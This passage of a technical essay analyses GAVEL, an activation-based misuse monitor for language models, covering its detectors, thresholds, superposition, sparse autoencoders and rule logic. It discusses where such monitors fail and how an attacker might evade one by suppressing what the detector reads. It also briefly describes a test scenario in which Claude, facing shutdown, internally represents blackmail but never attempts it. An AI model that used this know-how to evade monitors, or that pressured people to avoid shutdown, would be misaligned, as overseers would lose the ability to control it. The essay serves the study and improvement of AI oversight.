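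Because there are no neutral examples, each element also depends on the rest of the list. The "threaten" detector learns what is not a threat only from examples of the other 22 elements. If an operator removed "spread hate speech" and retrained, the detector would get less training in distinguishing threats from insults, even with the "threaten" dataset unchanged.

Rozenfeld and colleagues give each text a single label because separate datasets are easy to share and reuse, and because writing examples of every combination would be too expensive. The expense is a strong argument against writing new texts, since 23 elements form 253 pairs and 1,771 groups of three. But a developer could instead label the existing texts for all the elements they contain. This would take about 159,000 yes-or-no judgements (6,900 texts × 23 elements), which a language model could make cheaply, though not perfectly.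 However, every new element would require another pass over all the old datasets.

Another option is to leave doubtful labels out of the loss. The developer could mark payment as "unknown" for the threatening sentence, so that training doesn't push the payment score for that sentence up or down. Matched pairs of examples, as in *AASE*, can also help keep a detector from confusing a concept with the topic it often appears with. Pairing a threat about an unpaid bill with a polite reminder about the same bill would teach the detector that the bill is not evidence of a threat. GAVEL's datasets have no such pairs, so if many of its threats concern money, the "threaten" detector may treat money as part of a threat.

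### Thresholds and running cost

Each element has its own threshold. Rozenfeld and colleagues set these thresholds by examining how the true and false positive rates changed as each threshold moved. They used 450 held-out misuse conversations, 50 from each of the nine categories, and 460 verified dialogues, 20 for each element.

The thresholds need to be strict because an element counts as present if even one token in the window passes. Suppose the "threaten" detector fires wrongly on one token in a thousand, and the errors are independent. In a harmless conversation of 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one false detection is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower this figure. Even so, a detector that looks accurate token by token can be unreliable over a long conversation. A rule that requires two elements is less likely to fire by mistake, since both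 have to be detected.

This calibration qualifies the claim that 300 short texts are enough to add an element. The short texts train the detector, but the developer also needs realistic conversations to set its thresholds. In these experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote both the calibration and test conversations, which covered the same nine categories. An operator with a new policy would have to produce similar conversations or accept less reliable thresholds. The published false positive rates also vary with the set-up. For e-commerce scams on Mistral-7B, the rate is 14% in the attention experiment and 0% in the main results.

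Running the detector takes little time or memory. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL with Mistral-7B on an RTX Ada 6000, a workstation graphics card. The model alone took 31.8 milliseconds per token, and GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds, or less than 1%. That adds about a tenth of a second to a 500-token reply, which takes about 16 seconds to generate. On commercial hardware that generates tokens much faster, the same delay would be a larger share of the total, about 4% if each token took 5 milliseconds. The detector needs about 150 MB of graphics memory. Adding rules that use the same elements doesn't require more passes through the detector, because a single pass gives the probabilities for all 23 elements.

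## What the method assumes about how concepts are represented

GAVEL's detector assumes that the model's activations are organised so that a small classifier can recover each concept in a rule, such as threats and taxes, even when other concepts are active at the same time. The pattern the classifier learns must also hold in other contexts and languages. If the rule is meant to govern the model's conduct, the classifier's output must reflect what the model is doing and not merely what the text mentions. There is good evidence that classifiers can detect many concepts, but much less that their outputs reflect what the model is doing.

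### Reading a concept from activations

The usual reason for expecting simple detectors to work is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a neural network represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space. The best-known illustration comes from the word vectors of 2013. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as though one direction represented gender. If "threat" also has a direction, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation can measure how much of it is present.

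*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all the features a network uses, from a weak version, which covers only some. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Mistral-7B, the model in most of GAVEL's experiments, arranges the days of the week in a circle, and Llama 3 8B represents the numbers it adds along a spiral. Researchers also found no linear representation of rare pairings, such as companies and their chief executives, in the two models they tested. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for language models of the usual type, but accepts that directions approximate some features, such as sentiment and refusal, well enough to be useful.

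The weak version is a safer assumption, but it supports few conclusions about any particular element. Lee and colleagues point out that finding a direction for sentiment doesn't show that there is one for sycophancy, and that a result on one model may not hold for another. They argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the test data.

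A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the concept is defined. In a 2023 study of a small model trained on records of Othello games, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers instead labelled each piece "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did represent the board, but in different terms from those the researchers first tried. The same could happen with GAVEL's elements. Someone writing rules may find it natural to separate "provide or give" from "send or transfer", but that distinction may not fit how the model represents these actions.

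GAVEL requires only that a small recurrent network can recover each concept. This is a weaker assumption than the linear hypothesis, because the network can combine its inputs nonlinearly. Suppose a model places the seven days at equal distances around a circle. A straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days because they are neighbours, but no straight line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. A linear probe for that second group would fail, while a nonlinear classifier could learn it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes a related distinction between representing a feature linearly and being able to read it out linearly, and shows that nonlinear decoders can achieve more than linear ones.

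This weaker claim seems to hold for many concepts. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports good accuracy on abstract concepts with probes of fewer than 80 parameters, and uses one to track "ambition" rising and falling in Llama-3-8B as words are added to the text. GAVEL's network is far larger, so it should have more than enough capacity.

A detector's success is harder to interpret when it has more parameters. If a probe with 80 parameters can detect ambition, the language model probably already represents that concept fairly directly. A detector with millions of parameters might instead construct the concept "threaten" from simpler cues, such as second-person pronouns, deadlines and words for harm. It could still be useful, but it would be more likely to fail when a threat lacked those cues.

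Lee and colleagues note that the main mathematical arguments for linear structure apply only to a model's last layer, just before it computes the probabilities of the next token. GAVEL uses attention outputs from the middle and later layers, so the evidence for its elements has to come from experiments.

### Several concepts at once

Rozenfeld and colleagues trained the detector on one element at a time, but their rules require it to recognise a threat in a conversation that also mentions taxes, bank accounts and official titles.

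This could be difficult because of superposition. A model represents many more features than it has dimensions, which it can do only by using directions that aren't all perpendicular to each other. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes the resulting interference: activating one feature also activates others to a lesser extent. A simple model of an activation h is

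h = Σ aᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly that concept is active. To read a target concept t, we multiply h by the target's direction:

vₜ · h = aₜ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vₜ)

The sum on the right runs over all the other concepts. Each vᵢ · vₜ is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical.

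Suppose the text contains no threat, so aₜ = 0, but "taxation", "payment tools" and "send or transfer" are each active with strength 1. If each has a cosine of 0.1 to "threaten", together they add 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the reading for "threaten". A threshold of 0.25 might have worked well on texts with one concept each, but here it produces a false detection. Interference can also hide a concept. If the three cosines were −0.1, a real threat of strength 1 would read as 0.7, and a threshold of 0.8 would miss it.

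Unrelated concepts should interfere much less than this. Each of Mistral-7B's attention outputs has 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, positive or negative. The errors partly cancel, so 25 unrelated concepts at full strength would typically shift the reading by only about 0.08. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the number of features a model can store while still allowing linear readout can grow exponentially with its number of neurons. But the elements in a safety rule tend to be related. Threats and hate speech often occur together, as do payments and transfers, so we have no reason to expect their directions to be random relative to each other.

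A trained detector can compensate for some of this. Training can give it weights that differ from the concept's own direction, so that it responds to threats while cancelling the contribution of payments. But it can learn to do this only for concepts in its training data. GAVEL's training data includes the other 22 elements but not, say, medical emergencies or school discipline. GAVEL's single-label training can also make the detector overcompensate.

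The only direct evidence that elements remain detectable together is that in 54% of dialogues, a single token had several elements above their thresholds. In the main text of the GAVEL paper, this is a share of the malicious dialogues that GAVEL detected, but in an appendix it is a share of all dialogues in the evaluation, so it's unclear whether harmless conversations are included. In one plotted example, "engage emotionally" and "build trust" rise together as a model grooms a victim. Rozenfeld and colleagues conclude that the detector separates concepts that occur together.

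But the figure doesn't show that the high outputs were correct. Checking that would require human labels of which elements each token contains, and Rozenfeld and colleagues report none. Interference would also produce joint detections. If the "build trust" detector fired on every compliment because flattery and trust have similar directions, the share of dialogues with joint detections would be as high or higher. The romance scam rule would then be weaker than it looks, because one compliment could satisfy two of its three conditions, which are emotional engagement, a request or a payment tool, and either trust-building or a human persona.

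The false positive rate of the rule for tax scams is more informative. If taxes often set off the "threaten" detector, the rule would often fire on harmless conversations about tax. The rule's false positive rate was 0% in all three languages tested, so taxation doesn't seem to set off the "threaten" detector often.

Concepts can also appear together because the model itself associates them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies Anthropic's Claude models with a technique called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction that makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to produce that token now or later. Applied to an activation, it gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say. When the researchers gave a model a list of animals, the lens showed "whale",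 "submarine" and "ocean" after the first word, "shark", although hardly any of these had appeared in the text.

A "payment tools" detector might similarly fire when a conversation is about settling a bill but includes no mention of a payment tool. The detection would accurately reflect the concepts active in the model but wouldn't meet the element's written definition, which requires a payment instrument to be present. By contrast, when the list contained unrelated words, only about six of those already read were visible at any point, and later words soon displaced them. Detectors for unrelated elements of a rule therefore may not fire on the same token, which is one reason to collect detections over a longer window.

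Treating concepts as separable parts also faces a philosophical objection. Language models place words in a space where similar meanings are close together, and Grindrod has argued that this is a form of holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to one another. Features found with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations in terms of a large learned dictionary, seem to support the rival view that meanings have components. The meaning of "king", for example, might combine "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod replies that holism still holds, provided that the features are countable.

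Even if he is right, I think the consequences for monitoring are modest. GAVEL only needs a classifier that can tell threats from other things in the conversations it is likely to monitor. This is possible even if "threat" isn't a basic unit of meaning and depends on related notions such as warnings, demands and promises. But those related notions differ between settings. An operator who takes a "threaten" detector tested on tax scams and uses it for debt collection, where polite warnings about consequences are routine, has good reason to test it again.

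### Changes of language, context and data

Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote their training texts in English, then tested the rules for four randomly chosen kinds of misuse in English, Spanish and Mandarin, using Mistral-7B:

| Category | English TPR | English FPR | Spanish TPR | Spanish FPR | Mandarin TPR | Mandarin FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-LGBTQ | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
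| Phishing | 95% | 0% | 95% | 2% | 86% | 1% |
| Delusion | 90% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 90% | 1% |
| Tax scam | 86% | 0% | 97% | 0% | 98% | 0% |

The true positive rate stays at or above 86%, and the false positive rate stays at or below 2%. A detector that had learned only English wording could not achieve these rates, so they are strong evidence that the activations represent something more abstract.

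Oddly, the tax scam rule works better in Spanish and Mandarin than in English. If each figure comes from about 100 conversations, as in the main evaluation, a gap of 11 or 12 points is larger than chance would usually produce. The threats in the Spanish and Mandarin conversations may be more blatant. The detector may also give higher scores in languages for which nobody calibrated its thresholds, but then the false positive rate should have risen too, and it stayed at zero. The test covers only whole rules in widely spoken languages, so it doesn't show how individual elements behave or what happens in languages that the model handles poorly.

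Gurnee and colleagues found a mechanism that could explain this kind of transfer. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". In the middle layers, the lens showed the English word "big" alongside the Chinese answer. When they replaced the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long", so at least part of the computation used a representation aligned with English. If Mistral-7B works similarly, it would be reasonable to train detectors on English text and use them in other languages.

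Context may be a bigger problem than language. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The changes mainly affect information relevant to the conversation, while representations of generic information stay largely the same.

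This matters most for elements that depend on the model's own assessment of a claim. "Conspiratorial" covers endorsing conspiracies and misinformation. If its detector relies partly on a sense that the claims are false, its signal could fade as a long conversation draws the model into a user's delusion, which is when an operator would want an alarm. GAVEL did catch 90% of the English delusion conversations, so any such fading didn't prevent most detections there. GAVEL's window usually covers the whole conversation, so a detection near the start would still count later. "Taxation" is probably safer, since whether a conversation is about tax seldom changes as it goes on.

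Detectors can also fail when new data differ from the training data in less obvious ways. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests. Their accuracy was above 98% on data like their training set but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. But *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes trained on synthetic data reached an average AUC above 0.91 on varied real-world datasets.

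Part of the disagreement may arise because accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on a threshold. Suppose every score drops by 0.4 on a new dataset. The AUC stays the same because the order of the scores hasn't changed, but a threshold of 0.5 may now miss nearly every violation. The concept would still be readable, but the deployed detector would be close to useless until someone adjusted the threshold.

GAVEL uses fixed thresholds, so it is exposed to this problem. On Mistral-7B, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of conversations from DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues, and 8.8% of those from UltraChat. The rates differ this much even though neither collection resembles the misuse that the rules target. UltraChat is probably closer to what a deployed chatbot would handle.

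### Decoding a concept and showing that the model uses it

Probes began as a diagnostic tool, used to find what information a linear classifier could decode at each layer, as Kramár and colleagues note, and only later became safety monitors. Diagnosis required only that the information be present. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that finding information in an activation doesn't explain how the model uses it to produce an output.

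Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated the gap with passages whose language was evident but never named. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed the word "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The researchers then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now named the language as French and changed its choice of author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages. A detector for "Spanish" would have given a similar reading in every task, although the model relied on that representation in only some of them.

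Another of their experiments suggests that a detector may draw mostly on activity with little influence on what the model reports. The researchers computed concept vectors from average activations, much as in the difference-of-means method, and split each into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. But when they asked the model to think of an item and then name it, swapping that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. An ordinary classifier will use whatever activity best separates its training examples, whether or not that activity influences what the model reports.

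The same work gives reason to worry about mere mentions of a concept. When the researchers told models to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept often appeared in the lens. Mentioning the concept could have almost as strong an effect as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model *not* to think about a concept often failed too. In a test of 40 concepts, the forbidden concept reached the lens's top five words in nearly every trial.

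If GAVEL's detectors read similar activity, an operator's instructions could interfere with them. A system prompt containing "never threaten a customer" might make the "threaten" concept more active in every conversation. Rozenfeld and colleagues don't report testing this, though the test would be easy to run.

A concept can be relevant to the model's reasoning without describing its behaviour. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. While the model was reading the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail", and just before the reply it showed "threatening". Yet in 180 runs across six versions of the scenario, the unmodified model never attempted blackmail. An auditor would want to know that the concept was active, but a rule that stopped the model whenever "blackmail"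 appeared would have interrupted replies in which the model did nothing wrong.

These findings come from Claude models and mostly concern concepts with one-word names, so they may not carry over exactly to GAVEL's smaller open models. They do show that a reading of a concept inside the model can be accurate without correctly describing the model's behavior.

A monitor can still be useful if what it detects doesn't cause the behaviour. If "threaten" reliably accompanies threats and is otherwise rare, the rule will work on ordinary traffic. Causation matters when someone tries to evade the monitor. Rozenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might get a model to misbehave without activating the relevant elements, but they expect this to be difficult, because a tax scam that suppresses the threat loses much of its force. That argument works only if the model needs what the detector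 reads in order to make the threat, since an attacker could remove a by-product and leave the threat intact.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a decoded concept by changing its activations and observing what it does. Gurnee and colleagues asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such replacements produced the answer matching the new concept 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In those cases, the model was using the decoded concept.

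A similar test for "threaten" could start with a model that is impersonating a tax official. The researchers would remove the part of the activations that the detector responds to and let the model continue. If the model still demanded money, but politely, the detector would have been responding to something that helped produce the threat. If the model kept making threats while the detector no longer fired, they would have found a way to evade the rule. They would also need to remove random components of the same size, to check that any change in behaviour didn't just come from damaging the model. To test the reverse, they would add the same component to an honest answer about tax and see whether the model starts threatening people.

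This is harder with GAVEL than with a linear probe, because GAVEL's detector combines fourteen layers nonlinearly and has no single direction to remove. Researchers could instead use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They would take two matched conversations, one with a threat and one with a polite reminder, and copy the relevant attention outputs from the first into the second. If the reminder turned into a threat, those outputs would contain something the model uses to produce threats. Rozenfeld and colleagues evaluated only detection, so it is unknown whether any of the 23 elements would pass this test.

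## Taking elements from sparse autoencoders instead of labelled examples

Rozenfeld and colleagues started from the concepts that their policies needed and had a language model write examples of each. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands or even millions of recurring patterns, called features, from a model's activations without labels, and researchers then work out what each one means. If one feature meant "threat" and another "taxation", an operator could build the rule against tax scams from existing features. This works only if each feature fires on everything its name covers and on little else.

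### How an SAE produces a vocabulary

An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f, which gives the strength of each feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero, or in some designs everything below a learned threshold, so most entries of f are 0. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space. The decoder adds these directions together in proportion to their strengths. Superposition is the reason the list has to be longer than the activation. Training minimises

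L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalises using many features. S(f) can be the sum of the feature strengths (the L1 penalty) or the number of nonzero features (the L0 penalty), and λ sets the penalty's weight. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the L0 penalty on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features and aimed for an average of 80 or 160 active features per token.

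A sparse autoencoder's loss rewards rebuilding activations from a few features, and no part of it refers to meaning. Researchers hope that the most efficient way to do this is to give each recurring concept its own feature.

### From a numbered feature to a condition in a rule

The features of a trained SAE are numbered but not named. Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the texts on which it fires most strongly and asking a language model what they have in common. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, did this for 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model. They ran 1.7 million sentences through the model, kept the 16 contexts in which each feature fired most strongly, and had GPT5-mini write a short description of the feature.

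Some of the features would suit a rule. Feature 18379 fires on instructions to act in a user interface, especially the verb "click", which is close to GAVEL's element "click or enter". Other features would be unsuitable, such as feature 11714, whose description covers file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal".

A rule could then contain a condition such as "feature 18379 has a strength above 2". The rule must also specify the language model, the layer and the exact SAE, because the feature number is meaningless without them. Feature strengths aren't probabilities, and someone has to calibrate each cutoff on realistic text, as with GAVEL's thresholds.

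The descriptions are hypotheses drawn from a feature's strongest examples. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that these are only correlational, since they don't predict what would change if someone switched the feature off. They tested whether the output tokens that a feature most promotes form a coherent group, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. That share depends on where they set the cutoffs, and a feature for something as varied as threats could fail the test and still be useful. But the result suggests that many features don't fit a neat one-line label.

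One can also start from a behaviour and look for its feature. To find a feature for refusal, He et al. wrote an example in which a model refuses to explain hacking, then ranked the features by how often and how strongly they fired on the refusal. This is more useful to someone with a policy to enforce, but it needs labelled text again. One example may be enough to find a candidate feature, but showing that it fires on every refusal would take many more.

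### What the data contain and what a policy needs

An SAE learns features for whatever helps reconstruct the activations in its training data. He et al. trained theirs on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages that presumably contains few examples of fraudsters posing as tax officials. An SAE may therefore have many features for punctuation but none for a pattern that is important to an operator. An excitation dataset, by contrast, can target a company's internal policy that hardly anyone has written about, but it covers only the concepts that someone thought to include.

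The SAE's location in the model also matters. GAVEL's detector uses attention outputs. He et al. found that replacing activations with their SAEs' reconstructions generally reduced the model's performance more at the attention outputs than at the other two places they tested. An SAE vocabulary for the activations GAVEL uses may therefore be relatively poor.

### Dictionaries of different sizes contain different units

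If language models had a fixed set of basic concepts and SAEs found it, a safety team could adopt that list as chemists use the periodic table. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

One test of completeness used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If an added feature made the smaller SAE reconstruct activations more accurately, it carried information that SAE had lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that fires on the phrase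 "make sure".

Larger dictionaries also sometimes split a broad feature into narrower ones, such as "mathematics" into "algebra" and "geometry". This is called feature splitting, and a rule can account for it by listing the narrower features. Merging several concepts into one feature causes more trouble. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features and activate two of them for a blue square. An SAE with room for nine can give each combination its own feature and activate only one, which the sparsity penalty favours.

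Leask and colleagues found such merging by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The feature for "Einstein" broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. To check that the parts made sense, they asked GPT-4o-mini to pick the original feature from five candidates, given descriptions of its parts. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown was far from complete.

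Merging could break a rule that combines elements to detect tax scams. A large dictionary might represent "pay your taxes or go to prison" with a single feature for tax threats and leave the separate features for "threat" and "taxation" inactive. A rule that required both would miss the scam even though the SAE had represented it. Leask and colleagues studied only two fairly small models, and they don't rule out that another method could find canonical units. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

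### Features that miss what their labels imply

A label based on examples that activate a feature gives no information about the cases where the feature stays inactive. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured part of this gap. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and calculated the share of new texts that activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity.

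Most features did well. In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had a high interpretability score, meaning that a language model could use the description to predict where the feature fired. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges confirmed that flaws in the texts did not cause these failures. They rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

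Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.85 to 0.87 for SAEs with a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. An operator who chooses a large dictionary to get more specific features will therefore tend to get less reliable ones. These averages may be too high, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that needed a long context to fire, which removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs.

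High sensitivity doesn't guarantee that a feature matches its label, because the new texts used to measure it imitate examples on which the feature already fires. If a "threat" feature fires only on threats of violence, the language model will write more threats of violence, and the feature will get a high score without being tested on a threat to sue.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified a reason an SAE would develop gaps of this kind. One feature in a Gemma 2 2B SAE seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead, and its direction included a component for beginning with S. When the researchers removed that component, switching off the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's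 ability to name the first letter. The specific feature had replaced the general one for this word, which the researchers call feature absorption.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They showed the cause in a toy experiment with an SAE trained on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only when another did, the SAE merged the two into the specific feature's latent, and the general feature's latent did not fire when both were present.

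### How a "threat" feature can miss legal threats

The same arithmetic applies to a safety rule. If activations had just two numbers, one for threats and one for legal action, a threat of violence would give (1, 0), and a threat to have someone arrested would give (1, 1).

The sensible dictionary has a feature for threats with the direction (1, 0) and one for legal action with the direction (0, 1). Rebuilding the legal threat takes both features at strength 1, for a total strength of 2.

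A second dictionary keeps the threat feature but replaces the other with a "legal threat" feature along (0.71, 0.71), also of length 1. At strength 1.41, this feature alone rebuilds (1, 1) as well as the first dictionary does. The total strength falls from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active features from two to one. Both versions of the sparsity penalty are therefore lower with the second dictionary.

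For this to work, the threat feature has to be zero on legal threats. The encoder can do this by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 1 − 0 = 1 for the threat of violence and 1 − 1 = 0 for the threat of arrest. A researcher who looked at the feature's strongest examples would see only threats and reasonably label it "threat".

Now take a rule that flags a conversation when "threat" and "taxation" both appear:

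| Message | "Threat" | "Legal threat" | "Taxation" | Rule naming "threat" | Rule naming either threat feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay your tax bill or we'll hurt your family | 1 | 0 | present | flags | flags |
| Pay your tax bill today or we'll have you arrested | 0 | 1.41 | present | misses | flags |
| Which travel costs can I deduct from my taxes? | 0 | 0 | present | passes | passes |

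The second message is a much more typical tax scam. Suppose legal threats make up 10% of threats in general but 80% of those in tax scams. If the feature misses legal threats and detects all others, it would catch 90% of threats in a general test, but the rule would catch only 20% of the scams. The general accuracy figure would hide this failure.

Adding "or legal threat" to the rule fixes this case, but the operator has to know that the second feature exists, and a large dictionary might have others for threats of deportation, eviction or exposure. The activations still contain the missing information. A classifier that read the first number would get 1 for both threats, which is one reason to train a detector on labelled examples instead.

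### SAE features against ordinary classifiers

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For the SAE version, they trained a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. For the other, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations. They then used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with the SAE classifiers among the candidates and once without.

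With plenty of balanced data, the SAE version was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected it to help more when data were scarce or unbalanced, because a small set of meaningful features should be easier to learn from. It gave no improvement on average in either case, with training sets ranging from 1,024 examples down to two. It also didn't help with wrongly labelled examples, and it often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language.

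These comparisons favour SAEs more than a test of a handwritten rule would, because the classifier could use up to 128 features to make up for gaps in any one of them. A rule that names a single feature cannot compensate in this way.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether individual SAE features detect the concepts in their labels, which is closer to a rule writer's situation. The researchers took 500 concept descriptions from existing feature labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A language model then wrote texts with and without each concept. The test set included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. The researchers scored each text by its highest-scoring token, much as GAVEL counts an element as present if one token passes the threshold.

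The competing methods had 144 training examples per concept, fewer than GAVEL uses. Simple methods such as difference-in-means were among the best detectors, while the SAEs were not competitive, even though the concepts came from their own labels. Inaccurate labels rather than bad features may explain some of the failures, but an operator who picks features by label would face both problems.

Defenders of SAEs have replied that these tests used them badly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAEs perform nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. Their result concerns steering, in which researchers change activations to alter what a model writes, so it does not overturn the detection result. Relying on supervision also removes part of the appeal of SAEs, which is that their vocabulary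 needs no labelled examples.

Another group has reported that classifiers using SAE features outperform those using a model's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), attributes part of the disagreement to the favourable study's baseline, which read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the baseline combine information from all the tokens, much of the apparent advantage disappeared. Differences in models, data and feature selection may account for the rest of the disagreement.

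Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised classifier when the target is already known. They see a better case for SAEs when the goal is to discover concepts or to reuse one detailed vocabulary for many questions. They also warn against treating a feature that doesn't fire as proof that the information is absent, which is the mistake in the tax scam rule. A safety policy usually starts with a known target, so their advice favours trained detectors. An SAE could still help the person writing the policy. If several features fired on a new kind of scam, they might reveal a tactic that the existing elements don't cover, and the developer could write an excitation dataset for it.

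### Concept bottlenecks and hidden information

Concept bottleneck models take the use of named concepts further by building them into the prediction itself. The model first estimates a fixed list of concepts from its input and then computes its answer from those estimates alone:

c = g(x), y = h(c)

Here x is the input, c is the list of concept scores and y is the answer. A model that identifies birds might first estimate wing colour and beak shape. People can read the concept scores behind an answer and correct a wrong score to see whether the answer changes.

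However, researchers have found that a score can carry information beyond the concept it is named after, a problem called leakage. Suppose a developer trains both steps together to detect scams, and one concept is "threat". The first step might learn to output 0.95 for threats in scams and 0.85 for threats in crime stories. A reader would correctly conclude that both texts contain a threat, but the second step could separate them with a cutoff of 0.9, so the score would also encode whether the text was a scam. If a reviewer then raised the crime story's score to 1 because it does contain a threat, the model would classify the story as a scam.

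GAVEL avoids the main causes of leakage. Its detectors learn from labels for elements and never from a rule's verdict, so training does not push them to encode extra information about the verdict in their scores. The rule also uses only whether each score passed its threshold, which discards the difference between 0.85 and 0.95. Replacing the written rule with a classifier trained on the raw scores would remove the second protection, and training the detectors together with that classifier would also remove the first.

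A bottleneck is harder to build into a language model that writes text. A few dozen named concepts can't hold everything the model needs to choose its next word, so the model also needs an unlabelled channel. Information about a threat could pass through that channel while the "threat" score stayed low.

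## Combining detections into a rule

GAVEL's detector produces 23 probabilities for every token, so a conversation of 2,000 tokens yields 46,000 numbers. A rule has to reduce these to a yes or no and specify the response to a yes, such as stopping the model.

### From token probabilities to a yes or no

The system compares each probability with the threshold that the developer has calibrated for that element. It then looks back over a window of the last N tokens:

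W_t = {max(1, t − N + 1), …, t}

where t is the current token. If N is 100, the window at token 250 covers tokens 151 to 250. At token 40 it covers tokens 1 to 40, because the conversation has no earlier ones.

The presence vector s_t has one entry per element, which is 1 if the element passed its threshold on any token in the window and 0 otherwise. The vector doesn't record how often an element appeared, how strongly, or in what order.

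A rule pairs an action with a Boolean formula over these entries. The formula can use ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not). When it becomes true, the rule fires and the system carries out the action.

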